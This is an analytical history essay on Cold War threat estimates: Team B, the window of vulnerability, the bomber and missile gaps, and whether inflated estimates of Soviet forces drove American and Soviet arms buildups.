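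The article gave new support to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the intelligence agencies' work and wanted outsiders to write a rival estimate. President Ford rejected the idea in 1975 but accepted it the next year, when hard-liners in his own party were challenging him for the presidential nomination. George Bush, then director of the CIA, gave a group of outside experts the same information that the government's own analysts had. The group, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, a prominent critic of arms talks with the Soviet Union.

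The CIA has since released their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). According to its introduction, the assignment was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the NIEs had judged. The organisers deliberately chose members with a "more somber view" of the threat and gave them at most twelve weeks. A group picked and instructed this way could show how strong the pessimistic case was, but it was badly placed to judge whether that case was correct.

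Team B concluded that the NIEs had consistently underestimated the scope and threat of Soviet programmes. It blamed "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. One example it gave was the belief that Soviet programmes were mainly reactions to American ones. Team B believed that Soviet leaders sought superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and it warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

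Wohlstetter's launcher counts could not show why a country built more than expected. It might have wanted superiority or parity, or its factories might have needed the work. Wohlstetter himself warned against overcorrecting for underestimates.

Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, praised the exercise for its method. In 1977 a Senate committee found serious shortcomings in it, and the government did not repeat it. But by then the official estimates were moving towards Team B's conclusions.

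### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s many American strategists feared that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs in a surprise attack, using only 210 of its own 1,400 ICBMs. The United States would still have submarines and bombers, but ICBMs were its only weapons able to destroy missiles in Soviet silos. A president might therefore have to choose between giving way and attacking Soviet cities, which would bring an attack on American cities in return. Strategists expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade, and they called this period the window of vulnerability.

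The fear depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Analysts measure accuracy by the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Halving that distance improves a warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo about as much as multiplying its yield by eight. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) compares the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry.

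| | US intelligence estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first MIRVed missiles | 470 m, then about 400 m after Team B | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved missiles, in service from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Pressure that the strongest silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 pounds per square inch |
| ICBM warheads in 1988 | About 10,000 (forecast of 1981–82) | Roughly 6,300–6,500 |

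The last Soviet figure is the sum of the missiles in Podvig's deployment table, and the forecast beside it assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore the limits in the SALT II arms treaty. The accuracy figures are more telling, because the estimate that Team B attacked as complacent already overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the revision overstated it further. Soviet crews tested the improved missiles over about 6,300 km, well short of the distance to American silos, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war than in the tests.

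Podvig concludes that the "window of vulnerability" never existed. A 1981 US National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet Union's chance of destroying any given Minuteman silo with two warheads at 75 to 80 percent. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991. Most Americans had stopped worrying before the Soviet archives opened. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft found a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible and recommended putting the new MX missile in the same Minuteman silos that had been considered vulnerable.

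This episode meets the first condition for a self-fulfilling belief, and probably the second. The estimates were too high, and Podvig describes the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to the Soviet programme. It is less clear how much of the buildup to attribute to Team B. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses this question.

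The later links are weak. The Soviet Union eventually deployed missiles accurate to 220 metres in 1988, after deciding to develop them in 1983. The decision came in the middle of the American buildup, but Podvig does not attribute it to the buildup, and Soviet engineers had been improving accuracy since the 1970s.

His evidence supports Team B's claim that Soviet programmes had a momentum of their own, but if the records are a fair guide, Team B was wrong about their purpose. In a dispute around 1970 that insiders called the "small civil war", Soviet leaders considered whether to keep their vulnerable missiles, which were useful only in a first strike, or build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose the retaliatory force. They then spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and radiation-resistant electronics, and dropped a guided warhead that would have made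 their missiles much more accurate.

The Soviet force was designed to survive an American attack, so it was in one sense a response to American weapons, but the details of the programme had more to do with Soviet industry. The leadership approved three different MIRVed missiles at once, largely to satisfy the competing design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. The plan called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no growth after that, whereas American analysts expected the numbers to keep rising.

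## The view that buildups are decided at home and threat estimates serve them

Rivalry between armed services could shape the American missile force, just as rivalry between design bureaus could shape the Soviet one. The political scientist Graham Allison raised this possibility in the mid-1970s when he asked who was racing whom. An air force competes with a navy for money every year, whatever a foreign power is doing, and it may watch the navy more closely than it watches the foreign power.

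Around 1960, American spy planes photographed a large radar at Sary Shagan in Soviet Central Asia, and intelligence experts suspected that it was part of an anti-ballistic missile system. George Kistiakowsky, who assessed the reports for President Eisenhower, later described the reaction in The New York Review of Books. The Air Force and the Navy began developing devices to get their missiles past a Soviet defence. The Army cited the same evidence as a reason to build an American defence, Nike Zeus, although a Soviet defence against American missiles wouldn't by itself make an American defence against Soviet missiles more useful.

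On this view, military services, weapons laboratories, contractors and political candidates want programmes for their own reasons, and they select or stretch estimates of the rival to justify them. The second link of a self-fulfilling belief, in which the estimate causes the buildup, is then missing. A race could still follow, because the rival has to deal with the new weapons.

Domestic interests can also explain a rival's buildup. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that the United States is not the main driver of the Chinese and Russian nuclear buildups, and that American officials should explain the internal causes better. Without evidence about both countries, it would be inconsistent to assume that domestic interests drive one country's weapons programmes while the other's simply respond to a threat.

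### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* bases its explanation of threat inflation on the imbalance between the few people who benefit from a weapon and the many who pay for it. Suppose a weapon costs $1 billion and brings 3,000 jobs to one city. If 150 million taxpayers share the cost equally, each pays about $7. The city's representatives will fight for the weapon, but hardly anyone will study Soviet missile accuracy to save $7. Because information about foreign threats is expensive to gather, the public gets most of it from the government and analysts with government ties.

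The chapter describes congressional defence committees as, in effect, real-estate committees, whose members want bases and contracts for their own districts and seldom question the threats used to justify those in a colleague's district. Contractors have too obvious an interest to say much about foreign dangers themselves, so they sponsor studies by nominally independent analysts, some of whom hope for consulting work or a government post. Critics make a similar complaint about technology companies that invoke China. None of this requires a conspiracy. Les Aspin, a congressman who later became Secretary of Defense, attributed the result to "1,001 individual and basically unrelated decisions".

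Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers overexpand, also describes how such groups combine. Those with a stake in military preparations, colonies or protected industries support one another's programmes, then defend the whole package as necessary for national survival. The package can be more belligerent than any of its supporters intended. According to Duck of Minerva's summary of the argument, *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, none of the groups really wants a war.

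These groups also have information that their critics lack. Before the First World War, the German army and navy kept secret the documents that showed serious flaws in their offensive plans, so civilians could not challenge the public case for those plans. Snyder (2003), in *Imperial Temptations*, also describes a civilian planning board in imperial Japan whose experts lost their jobs after they pointed out contradictions in the militarists' thinking.

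Snyder thinks people often come to believe what their predecessors said to gain an advantage. The Kaiser's ministers knew they were manipulating opinion, but their audiences believed what they were told. This makes the domestic explanation harder to separate from the one based on fear. A threat that one generation exaggerates to win a budget may frighten the next, and that fear may cause a buildup. But Snyder treats Germany and Japan as the extreme cases, and considers the United States and the Soviet Union better at learning from the reactions they provoked.

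### Estimating a threat and buying the answer

An agency that both estimates a threat and buys the weapons to meet it has an especially direct opportunity to exaggerate. In the 1950s, for example, the US Navy counted Soviet submarines and also asked for money to hunt them. When the United States created the CIA in 1947, officials generally understood that the Army, Navy and Air Force would keep the main responsibility for intelligence in their own fields. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, estimates of Soviet forces rested on contributions from the services for most of the 1950s, though CIA drafters could modify them.

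The errors in estimates of Soviet forces only partly support this view. The estimates were too high for submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters in the mid-1950s, but too low for ground forces in the early 1950s and for medium bombers from 1954 to 1957. Higher estimates of ground forces would have helped the American Army argue for money, and higher estimates of bombers would have helped the Air Force argue for air defences. Garthoff attributes most of the errors to the services, but says none of these had an important influence on national policy.

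The CIA has no weapons to buy, so its estimates should be more accurate than those of the military services. The Cato Institute chapter also predicts this, because accuracy is the CIA's mission. But it predicts that the CIA will shift its estimates towards the services', partly to avoid being alone in its view. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even having 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The State Department's intelligence office and all the military ones dissented, and the CIA abandoned the judgment under pressure two months later.

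That same April, officials completed NSC 68, a paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War. They used the CIA's somewhat inflated forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, but ignored the agency's view of what Soviet leaders would do with them. Garthoff thinks policymakers had largely agreed on their view of Soviet aims by 1946, and that early intelligence papers helped to consolidate it. This fits the idea that estimates serve policy, although policymakers may have sincerely believed their own view.

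### Overestimates as insurance

Even analysts with nothing to gain had a reason to estimate high. Garthoff recalls a common belief that an underestimate could lead to disaster, while an overestimate would only mean "over insurance". Intelligence officers therefore leaned towards the most plausible worst case. Between 1946 and 1952, worst-case estimates usually put the Soviet Union eighteen months to two years away from being able to attack the West, and the predicted date kept moving later as the years passed.

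It can be sensible for a weapons buyer to plan for a bad case. If having one missile too few does nine times as much harm as having one too many, the buyer should prepare for a number that the rival has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Suppose analysts think a rival is equally likely to have more or fewer than 200 missiles, but see a 10 percent chance of more than 500. The buyer should then plan against 500.

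Suppose the analysts have already made this allowance and report 500 as their estimate. A buyer who doubles the figure for safety, much as McNamara advised Kennedy to double the estimated requirement for strategic forces, will plan against 1,000. Neither has lied, but because both were cautious, the buildup is out of proportion to the evidence. Garthoff notes that policymakers should have decided whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Analysts sometimes made that choice for them by hedging.

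The comparison with insurance is also flawed because building too many missiles may lead a rival to build more, whereas buying too much fire insurance doesn't normally make a fire more likely. Garthoff found that analysts, with rare exceptions, treated Soviet plans as fixed and did not consider that American weapons, and the estimates behind them, might enlarge the Soviet threat.

### Why public debate leaves the error standing

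In a democracy, political opponents and journalists should expose an exaggerated threat. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asks why they failed before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Iraq and the United States were not in an arms race, but the obstacles to correcting an official claim are much the same in one.

One way governments can inflate a threat is by keeping contrary evidence secret. In October 2002 the Bush administration published parts of an intelligence estimate that supported its claims about Iraqi weapons, but kept secret forty caveats and dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau, for instance, had concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not for nuclear use. The government released the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion. In the case of the missile gap, according to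 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, officials kept the real state of Soviet forces secret for years.

The White House has more authority on national security than its critics, even when they have good evidence. Kaufmann cites a study of two weeks of American television news in early 2003. Officials made up more than half of the 393 people quoted on Iraq, and sceptical Americans made up 4 percent. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned the claims about Saddam Hussein's intentions or nuclear programme. Kaufmann thinks opposition parties are reluctant to object because they fear looking weak.

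Politicians can also use a threat to win votes by changing what voters think they are deciding. Suppose 60 of 100 voters oppose a missile programme because of its cost. If 15 of them come to see the vote as being about surviving a Soviet attack, the programme wins by 55 to 45, although nobody has changed their mind about the cost. Kaufmann describes the shift from containing Iraq to preventing an attack on Americans as a change of this kind. A challenger who claims that the country has fallen behind, as Kennedy did in 1960, has a further advantage, because the government may be unable to answer without revealing how it spies on the rival. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of overstatement by leaders preparing the public for sacrifice.

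False beliefs can also persist after the facts become public. In polls a year after the invasion of Iraq, 57 percent of Americans still believed that the country had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), Ronald Krebs disputes Kaufmann's explanation and offers a competing account of the public debate. According to FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), some critics blamed the intelligence agencies for exaggerating the threat, while others blamed pressure from the White House. Kaufmann blames the White House, but accepts that many experts in 2002 thought Iraq might well have active chemical and biological programmes. The evidence that secrecy hid important doubts is therefore stronger than the evidence that officials knew their main claims were false.

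### What the domestic explanation predicts

A programme driven by fear of a rival should slow when analysts lower their estimate of the threat, whereas supporters of a programme driven by domestic interests should find another reason to continue it. If domestic interests drive the programme, then when agencies disagree about the threat, the highest estimates should also come from those that would get the money. Neither of these last two predictions follows from the view that rivals arm for reasons of their own, since that view concerns the other country's decisions.

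American missile defence in the late 1960s seems to fit the first prediction. Plans to install McNamara's anti-Chinese system near large cities met strong opposition, and the Nixon administration cancelled them in early 1969. It then proposed Safeguard, which put the same system, without major technical changes, around missile silos to defend them against the Soviet Union. One senator remarked that about three months earlier the same Joint Chiefs of Staff had considered defending cities absolutely necessary. The new plan also had a political advantage, because far fewer voters lived near the silos.

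But the new reason had some basis, because the Soviet Union was adding more than 250 missile silos a year between 1967 and 1969, and the threat to American missiles was growing. Contracts and half-built factories can also keep a programme going after its original purpose has gone. Better evidence for the domestic explanation would be a new decision to go ahead after the threat had shrunk and no other danger had replaced it.

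The missile gap offers mixed evidence for the second prediction. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile programme, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. But the State Department, which had no missile programme of its own, gave estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's. Garthoff attributes the exaggeration mainly to missing information and worst-case assumptions.

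The timing of warnings is even weaker evidence. Two weeks before arms talks with the Soviet Union began in 1969, Time's *Arms Control* reported that the Pentagon was anxious that the public and the American delegation not underestimate the Soviet challenge. Officials protecting their programmes would have issued warnings then, but so would officials who sincerely thought the delegation might concede too much.

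The domestic explanation would be weaker if governments regularly cancelled weapons when the threat behind them turned out to be small, or if military services gave low estimates of the enemy forces that would justify their own budgets. It would also be weaker if private records showed leaders choosing a programme because an estimate had alarmed them, with little pressure from anyone who stood to gain.

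Interested groups also sometimes lose. The Army, its contractors and influential senators pressed for Nike Zeus, but Eisenhower refused to install it after his scientific advisers concluded that it would not work against a massed attack. The Cato Institute chapter allows for such defeats when other powerful groups would bear the cost. The Air Force, for example, may correct an Army exaggeration if the money would come out of its own budget. If the chapter is right, services and committee members should challenge one another's claims more often when defence budgets are falling, which is another way to test its argument.

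### Whether interest discredits a claim

An agency can profit from a true claim. People's interest in a threat may also result from their belief in it, because those who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of fighting it. Those who play down a threat can have interests too. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth about Soviet missiles than the Air Force was, but they were also competing with it for money.

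An agency's interests do, however, affect how much its warnings should change anyone's mind. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is building a large missile force. An agency with nothing to gain would warn of one 90 percent of the time if the rival were building it and 10 percent if it were not, so its warning should raise your estimate to about 79 percent. An agency that wants a new weapon might give the warning 95 percent of the time if the rival were building the force and 80 percent if it were not, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 34 percent.

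The numbers are illustrative, but they show why it would be a mistake to dismiss the threat because of who reported it. The interested agency's alarm still raises the probability of a threat, but so slightly that you need independent evidence, such as photographs that another agency has interpreted. A report of no threat from the interested agency would be stronger evidence, and would lower the estimate to about 10 percent.

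Kaufmann also suggests signs of inflation that outsiders can look for without guessing at officials' motives. Officials may choose the worst case on every question, even when the questions are largely unrelated, or hold reassuring evidence to a higher standard than alarming evidence. They may also argue in a circle, as the Bush administration did when it used Iraq's supposed weapons as evidence of hostile intentions and those intentions as evidence of the weapons.

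## How the bomber and missile gaps were estimated

The US government has declassified many of the estimates behind the bomber and missile gaps, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched the Soviet Union's Aviation Day display. Ten Bisons, new jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States, flew past, followed by two groups of nine. Air Force intelligence reasoned that the Soviet Union must have about twice as many Bisons as the attachés had counted. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the attachés had probably seen the same ten aircraft, perhaps every Bison then in existence, in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, treats this as an unconfirmed theory.

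Analysts also estimated production from the size of the single Moscow plant that made all the Bisons. They calculated its floor space from photographs that German aircraft had taken during the Second World War, and the attachés reported any extensions. The analysts assumed that the plant ran two shifts, that output would rise with practice as it did at American aircraft companies, and that a second plant would open once the first reached its peak. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had concluded that it would need about 500 to hit its presumed targets. Neither figure came from counting bombers, but they seemed to support each other.

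In March 1956, NIE 11-56 put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a turboprop heavy bomber, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. It acknowledged that there wasn't enough evidence to judge Soviet plans with confidence, and that Soviet leaders might concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what happened. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 used as tankers for in-flight refueling.

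CIA economists, who often traced Soviet goods by their serial numbers, were among the first to doubt the forecast. In photographs of Bisons near the plant, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists concluded that it built them in batches of five, and so was producing only about half as many. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, but even a small sample could be informative. If the plant had built Bisons in batches of ten, the chance that eight aircraft photographed at random would all come from the first half of a batch would have been less than 1 in 250.

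The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Its photographs of aircraft plants gave the CIA further evidence of low production, and the bomber forecasts came down. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared two successive National Intelligence Estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In November 1957 analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, but in December 1958 they expected 100 to 200.

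Kaplan doubts that the evidence alone settled the argument. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, while the Air Force and the CIA still disagreed about the Bison bomber. Analysts could now lower their bomber estimates and still believe that Moscow wanted a force able to destroy America's, because they expected it to build that force out of missiles. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence kept its figure of 500 but applied it to missiles instead of bombers.

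### The missile gap

From 1954 to March 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly accurate. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik six weeks later, they changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast a large force. The table shows successive estimates of the size of that force in mid-1961.

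| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| NIE 11-5-58, August 1958 | 500 some time in 1961, or at the latest in 1962, after 100 in 1960 |
| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | 140–200 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | 50–100, with dissents from "a few" to at least 120 |
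| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 10–25 (the force at the time of the estimate) |
| Later count | 4 |

The later count comes from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the figure of four to a 1961 NIE, but the September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25. The first two estimates counted missiles and the later ones counted launchers, but this difference explains only a little of the fall. The February 1960 estimate gave 140 to 200 launchers and 175 to 270 missiles.

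In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so the NIE charted several and carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Soviet Union turned out to have 91 launchers in mid-1963. The agencies' forecasts for that date were as follows:

| | February 1960 | August 1960 | June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 640 | 700 | 550 |
| State Department | No separate figure | Between 400 and 700 | 200–450 |
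| Main estimate (in August 1960, the CIA director's choice) | 350–450 | 400 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy | No separate figure | 200 | 100–200 |

In February 1960, the Army and Navy did not give separate figures for 1963, but they already favoured the low end of the range for 1961, about 140 launchers. The State Department and the Joint Staff, which works for the heads of all the armed services, favoured the high end. The Air Force went higher still. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the Air Force's intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be satisfied with a force that could deter an attack, or strike first if war seemed imminent.

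The agencies were mostly looking at the same evidence, so they disagreed mainly about what Soviet leaders wanted. However, the Air Force kept a list of suspected launch sites largely to itself, and an interagency committee had to formally request it. When the committee examined about 95 possible sites in the spring of 1960, it could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

### Why the missile estimates were wrong

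According to a footnote in the State Department's text of the August 1958 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, analysts originally chose the figures of 100 and 500 "arbitrarily" to show how fast the Soviet Union could produce and deploy missiles, not to estimate how many it wanted. John Eisenhower's memo on the December NIE omits this explanation when it reports that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961.

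In January 1960 the new Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts were now judging what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Senators suspected that officials had changed the method to make the gap disappear, and questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about it for hours. But the new method was more accurate, lowering the forecast for mid-1961 from 500 Soviet missiles to between 140 and 200. That was still at least 35 times too high. Analysts had misjudged Soviet intentions too, so mistaking capability for intention cannot be the whole explanation for the overestimates.

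Analysts estimated future Soviet forces partly by calculating what the Soviet Union would need. For the February 1960 estimate, they worked out how many missiles it would take to cripple American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, much as the targeting studies had done for bombers. This assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities as American ones, but the Soviet Union was at least as worried about the American and allied forces near its borders. In 1960 analysts thought it would want about 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not the United States, and it eventually deployed 709. They also expected the Soviet Union to copy the American practice of refuelling bombers in the air. In 1954 they forecast 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, but the Soviet Union acquired about 70. Garthoff calls assumptions like these "mirror-imaging". Team B later made the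 same charge against the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), but argued that mirror-imaging had led them to underestimate the Soviet threat.

Analysts also assumed that a country which kept testing a missile meant to deploy it widely. The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, launched satellites well but was a poor weapon, because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each launch site needed enormous support facilities. Soviet leaders put four into service and waited for a better design.

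Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the political benefits of a large missile force before he had one, so he did his best to hide the shortfall. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Khrushchev's deception made the American overestimate worse.

Most of all, analysts could not see enough of the Soviet Union. U-2s flew over it only 24 times, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The planes photographed the test ranges but missed most of the areas where the Soviet Union might have been deploying missiles. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights ended.

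Two documents in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) show how the estimators handled poor evidence on deployment. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the NIEs, admitted that the evidence was so poor that the office would have preferred to give no numbers, but it gave them because the missile was too important to leave out. In 1968 Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, recalled that the drafters had refused to treat a lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that no missiles had been deployed.

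That was reasonable based on the photographs alone. If ten missile sites were scattered at random and the photographs covered a tenth of the possible locations, the chance of missing all ten would be about 35 percent, so finding none would prove little. If the photographs covered three quarters of the locations, the chance would be about one in a million.

Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. An effort of that size should have left traces in sources other than photographs, but the CIA found none. Inlow and his colleagues noticed the problem in 1960, but the main estimate that August still projected 400 launchers for mid-1963.

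When the Soviet Union all but stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA and the armed services disagreed about why, and the test record alone could not show who was right. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had run into trouble. The Air Force thought the tests had gone so well that the Soviet Union no longer needed them and was already deploying the missile.

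### How satellites and a spy corrected them

In August 1960 Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite, returned a capsule of film with more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp, but they covered far more ground. In December another Corona mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

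Other clues pointed to a change in the Soviet programme. In October 1960 a new missile, the SS-7, exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow Radio reported that the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Nedelin, had died in an air crash, and American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the test range. They took months to work out what had happened. Once SS-7 tests resumed in early 1961, they had reason to think that the Soviet Union might be skipping the SS-6.

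Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and met their officers in April 1961. According to a report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a tremendous ICBM force that hardly existed. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because its leaders could direct the whole economy towards building them.

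A single source was not enough to overturn four years of estimates. The NIE of June 1961 cut the forecasts, but analysts still could not tell whether they had found so few sites because their coverage was poor or because few existed. Satellite photographs taken that summer settled the question by showing that many suspected sites had no missiles and that most of the real sites they found were still under construction. In early September a panel of outside missile experts concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads. The NIE of 21 September estimated 10 to 25 launchers and projected little growth in the coming months, though the Air Force again dissented.

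Penkovsky's report made it believable that the Soviet missile force was small, but only the satellite photographs ruled out a large one. Penkovsky might have been lying or misinformed, and he could report only what he had seen or heard. A satellite that covered most of the areas where missiles were likely to be based could show that they were not there.

### The opposite error

Satellites also made it much easier to forecast a year or two ahead, because missile sites take time to build and analysts could watch the construction. In October 1963 they had identified about 220 ICBM launchers, finished or unfinished, and expected 205 to 235 to be working by mid-1964. The force levelled off at 209. Steury (1996), a CIA collection of the estimates, notes that evidence was more solid for current and near-term forces than for later ones. Satellites could not reveal plans for silos that had not yet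 been started.

To forecast the later years, analysts had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted, as they had in 1960, and this time they guessed too low. In March 1963, the State Department's *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) reported no sign that Moscow was trying to "outstrip or even match" the United States in intercontinental weapons, and said that missile defence might be its largest new programme. That October, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) repeated that the Soviet Union did not seem to be seeking equal numbers, and forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969, when the actual number was 858.

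The next year's estimate was worse. The analysts kept the range of 400 to 700 but applied it to mid-1970, when the Soviet Union had 1,371 launchers, more than six times as many as in 1965. The Air Force again gave a higher estimate, but it was still only 600 to 900. In 1965 the main forecast for 1970 rose to between 500 and 800, still far too low.

Analysts in the 1960s had plausible reasons to expect the Soviet Union to stop short of parity. A few hundred well-protected missiles could have deterred an American attack, and analysts thought that the Soviet economy would struggle to pay for a larger force as well as missile defences and a space race. Officials' embarrassment over the missile gap, which is Wohlstetter's explanation, may also have contributed. But Garthoff finds it hard to understand why analysts did not expect the Soviet Union to seek parity. The United States also wanted its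 missiles mainly for deterrence, yet it had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Assuming that Soviet planners would think like Americans had misled analysts in the 1950s, but it would have made their estimates in the 1960s more accurate.

Even during the two gaps, analysts underestimated some Soviet weapons, including medium-range jet bombers and the shorter-range missiles that Wohlstetter mentioned. In 1956 they expected the Soviet Union to level off at about 700 of these bombers, but by 1960 it had more than twice as many. No agency was reliably right. The Army and Navy came closest in 1960 and the Air Force in 1964, so a president who had learned from the missile gap to trust the lowest estimate would have been badly wrong a few years later.

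The errors ran in the same direction for years at a time because analysts carried the same view of Soviet aims from one estimate to the next. The ICBM forecasts were too high from 1957 to 1961 and too low for most of the rest of the decade. The belief in a missile gap lasted almost four years, long enough for the United States to order many missiles.

A forecast can also get the size of a force right but the date wrong. In June 1961 the Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, the most extreme forecast of the controversy. The Soviet Union had four at the time and did not pass 1,450 until 1971.

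## Whether the false gaps set off the buildup they predicted

The forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles were far too high, so both gaps meet the first condition for a self-fulfilling belief. American records show fairly well how those forecasts affected American weapons programmes. The reasons the Soviet Union went on to build more than a thousand ICBMs are less clear, because few documents about that decision have come out of the Soviet archives.

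### More money for bombers

In the spring and summer of 1956, Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on American air power. Air Force generals testified that the Soviet Union would soon have the larger fleet of long-range bombers. According to The Strategy Bridge, many people believed the United States would be vulnerable to a disarming attack unless it built its new B-52 bombers faster. Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for.

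The inflated bomber estimate did bring extra money, though the Air Force was already buying B-52s and would have bought many more anyway. The Soviet Union did not respond with a bomber buildup, so the prediction did not fulfil itself. From 1945 until the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defences than on its own long-range nuclear forces. Those defences were partly a response to American bombers, but the spending began long before the 1956 hearings and threatened no American city.

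### Sputnik and the Gaither report

The American missile programme began before the missile gap. Eisenhower gave Atlas, the first American ICBM, top priority in 1955, and the Navy began work on Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch under water, in 1956. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that could sit in an underground silo ready to launch almost immediately, was approved in early 1958.

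The inflated estimates were not the only cause of the buildup, because Sputnik, a real event, pushed up both the estimates and the spending. Congress might have voted about as much money if analysts had forecast 50 Soviet missiles instead of 500. In a 1968 review, the CIA concluded that its estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis but had not caused it. It gave more weight to the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on officials, legislators and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it admitted that the administration's critics and defenders had both used the estimates in public.

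In November 1957 a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, which Eisenhower had originally asked to study civil defence, gave him a much more alarming report than he wanted. According to The New York Review of Books, the panel predicted that as many as 150 Soviet ICBMs might be aimed at the United States by 1959. It wanted to raise the planned American force from 80 ICBMs to 600 and to build fallout shelters across the country. Together these would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than the country then spent on defence in a year.

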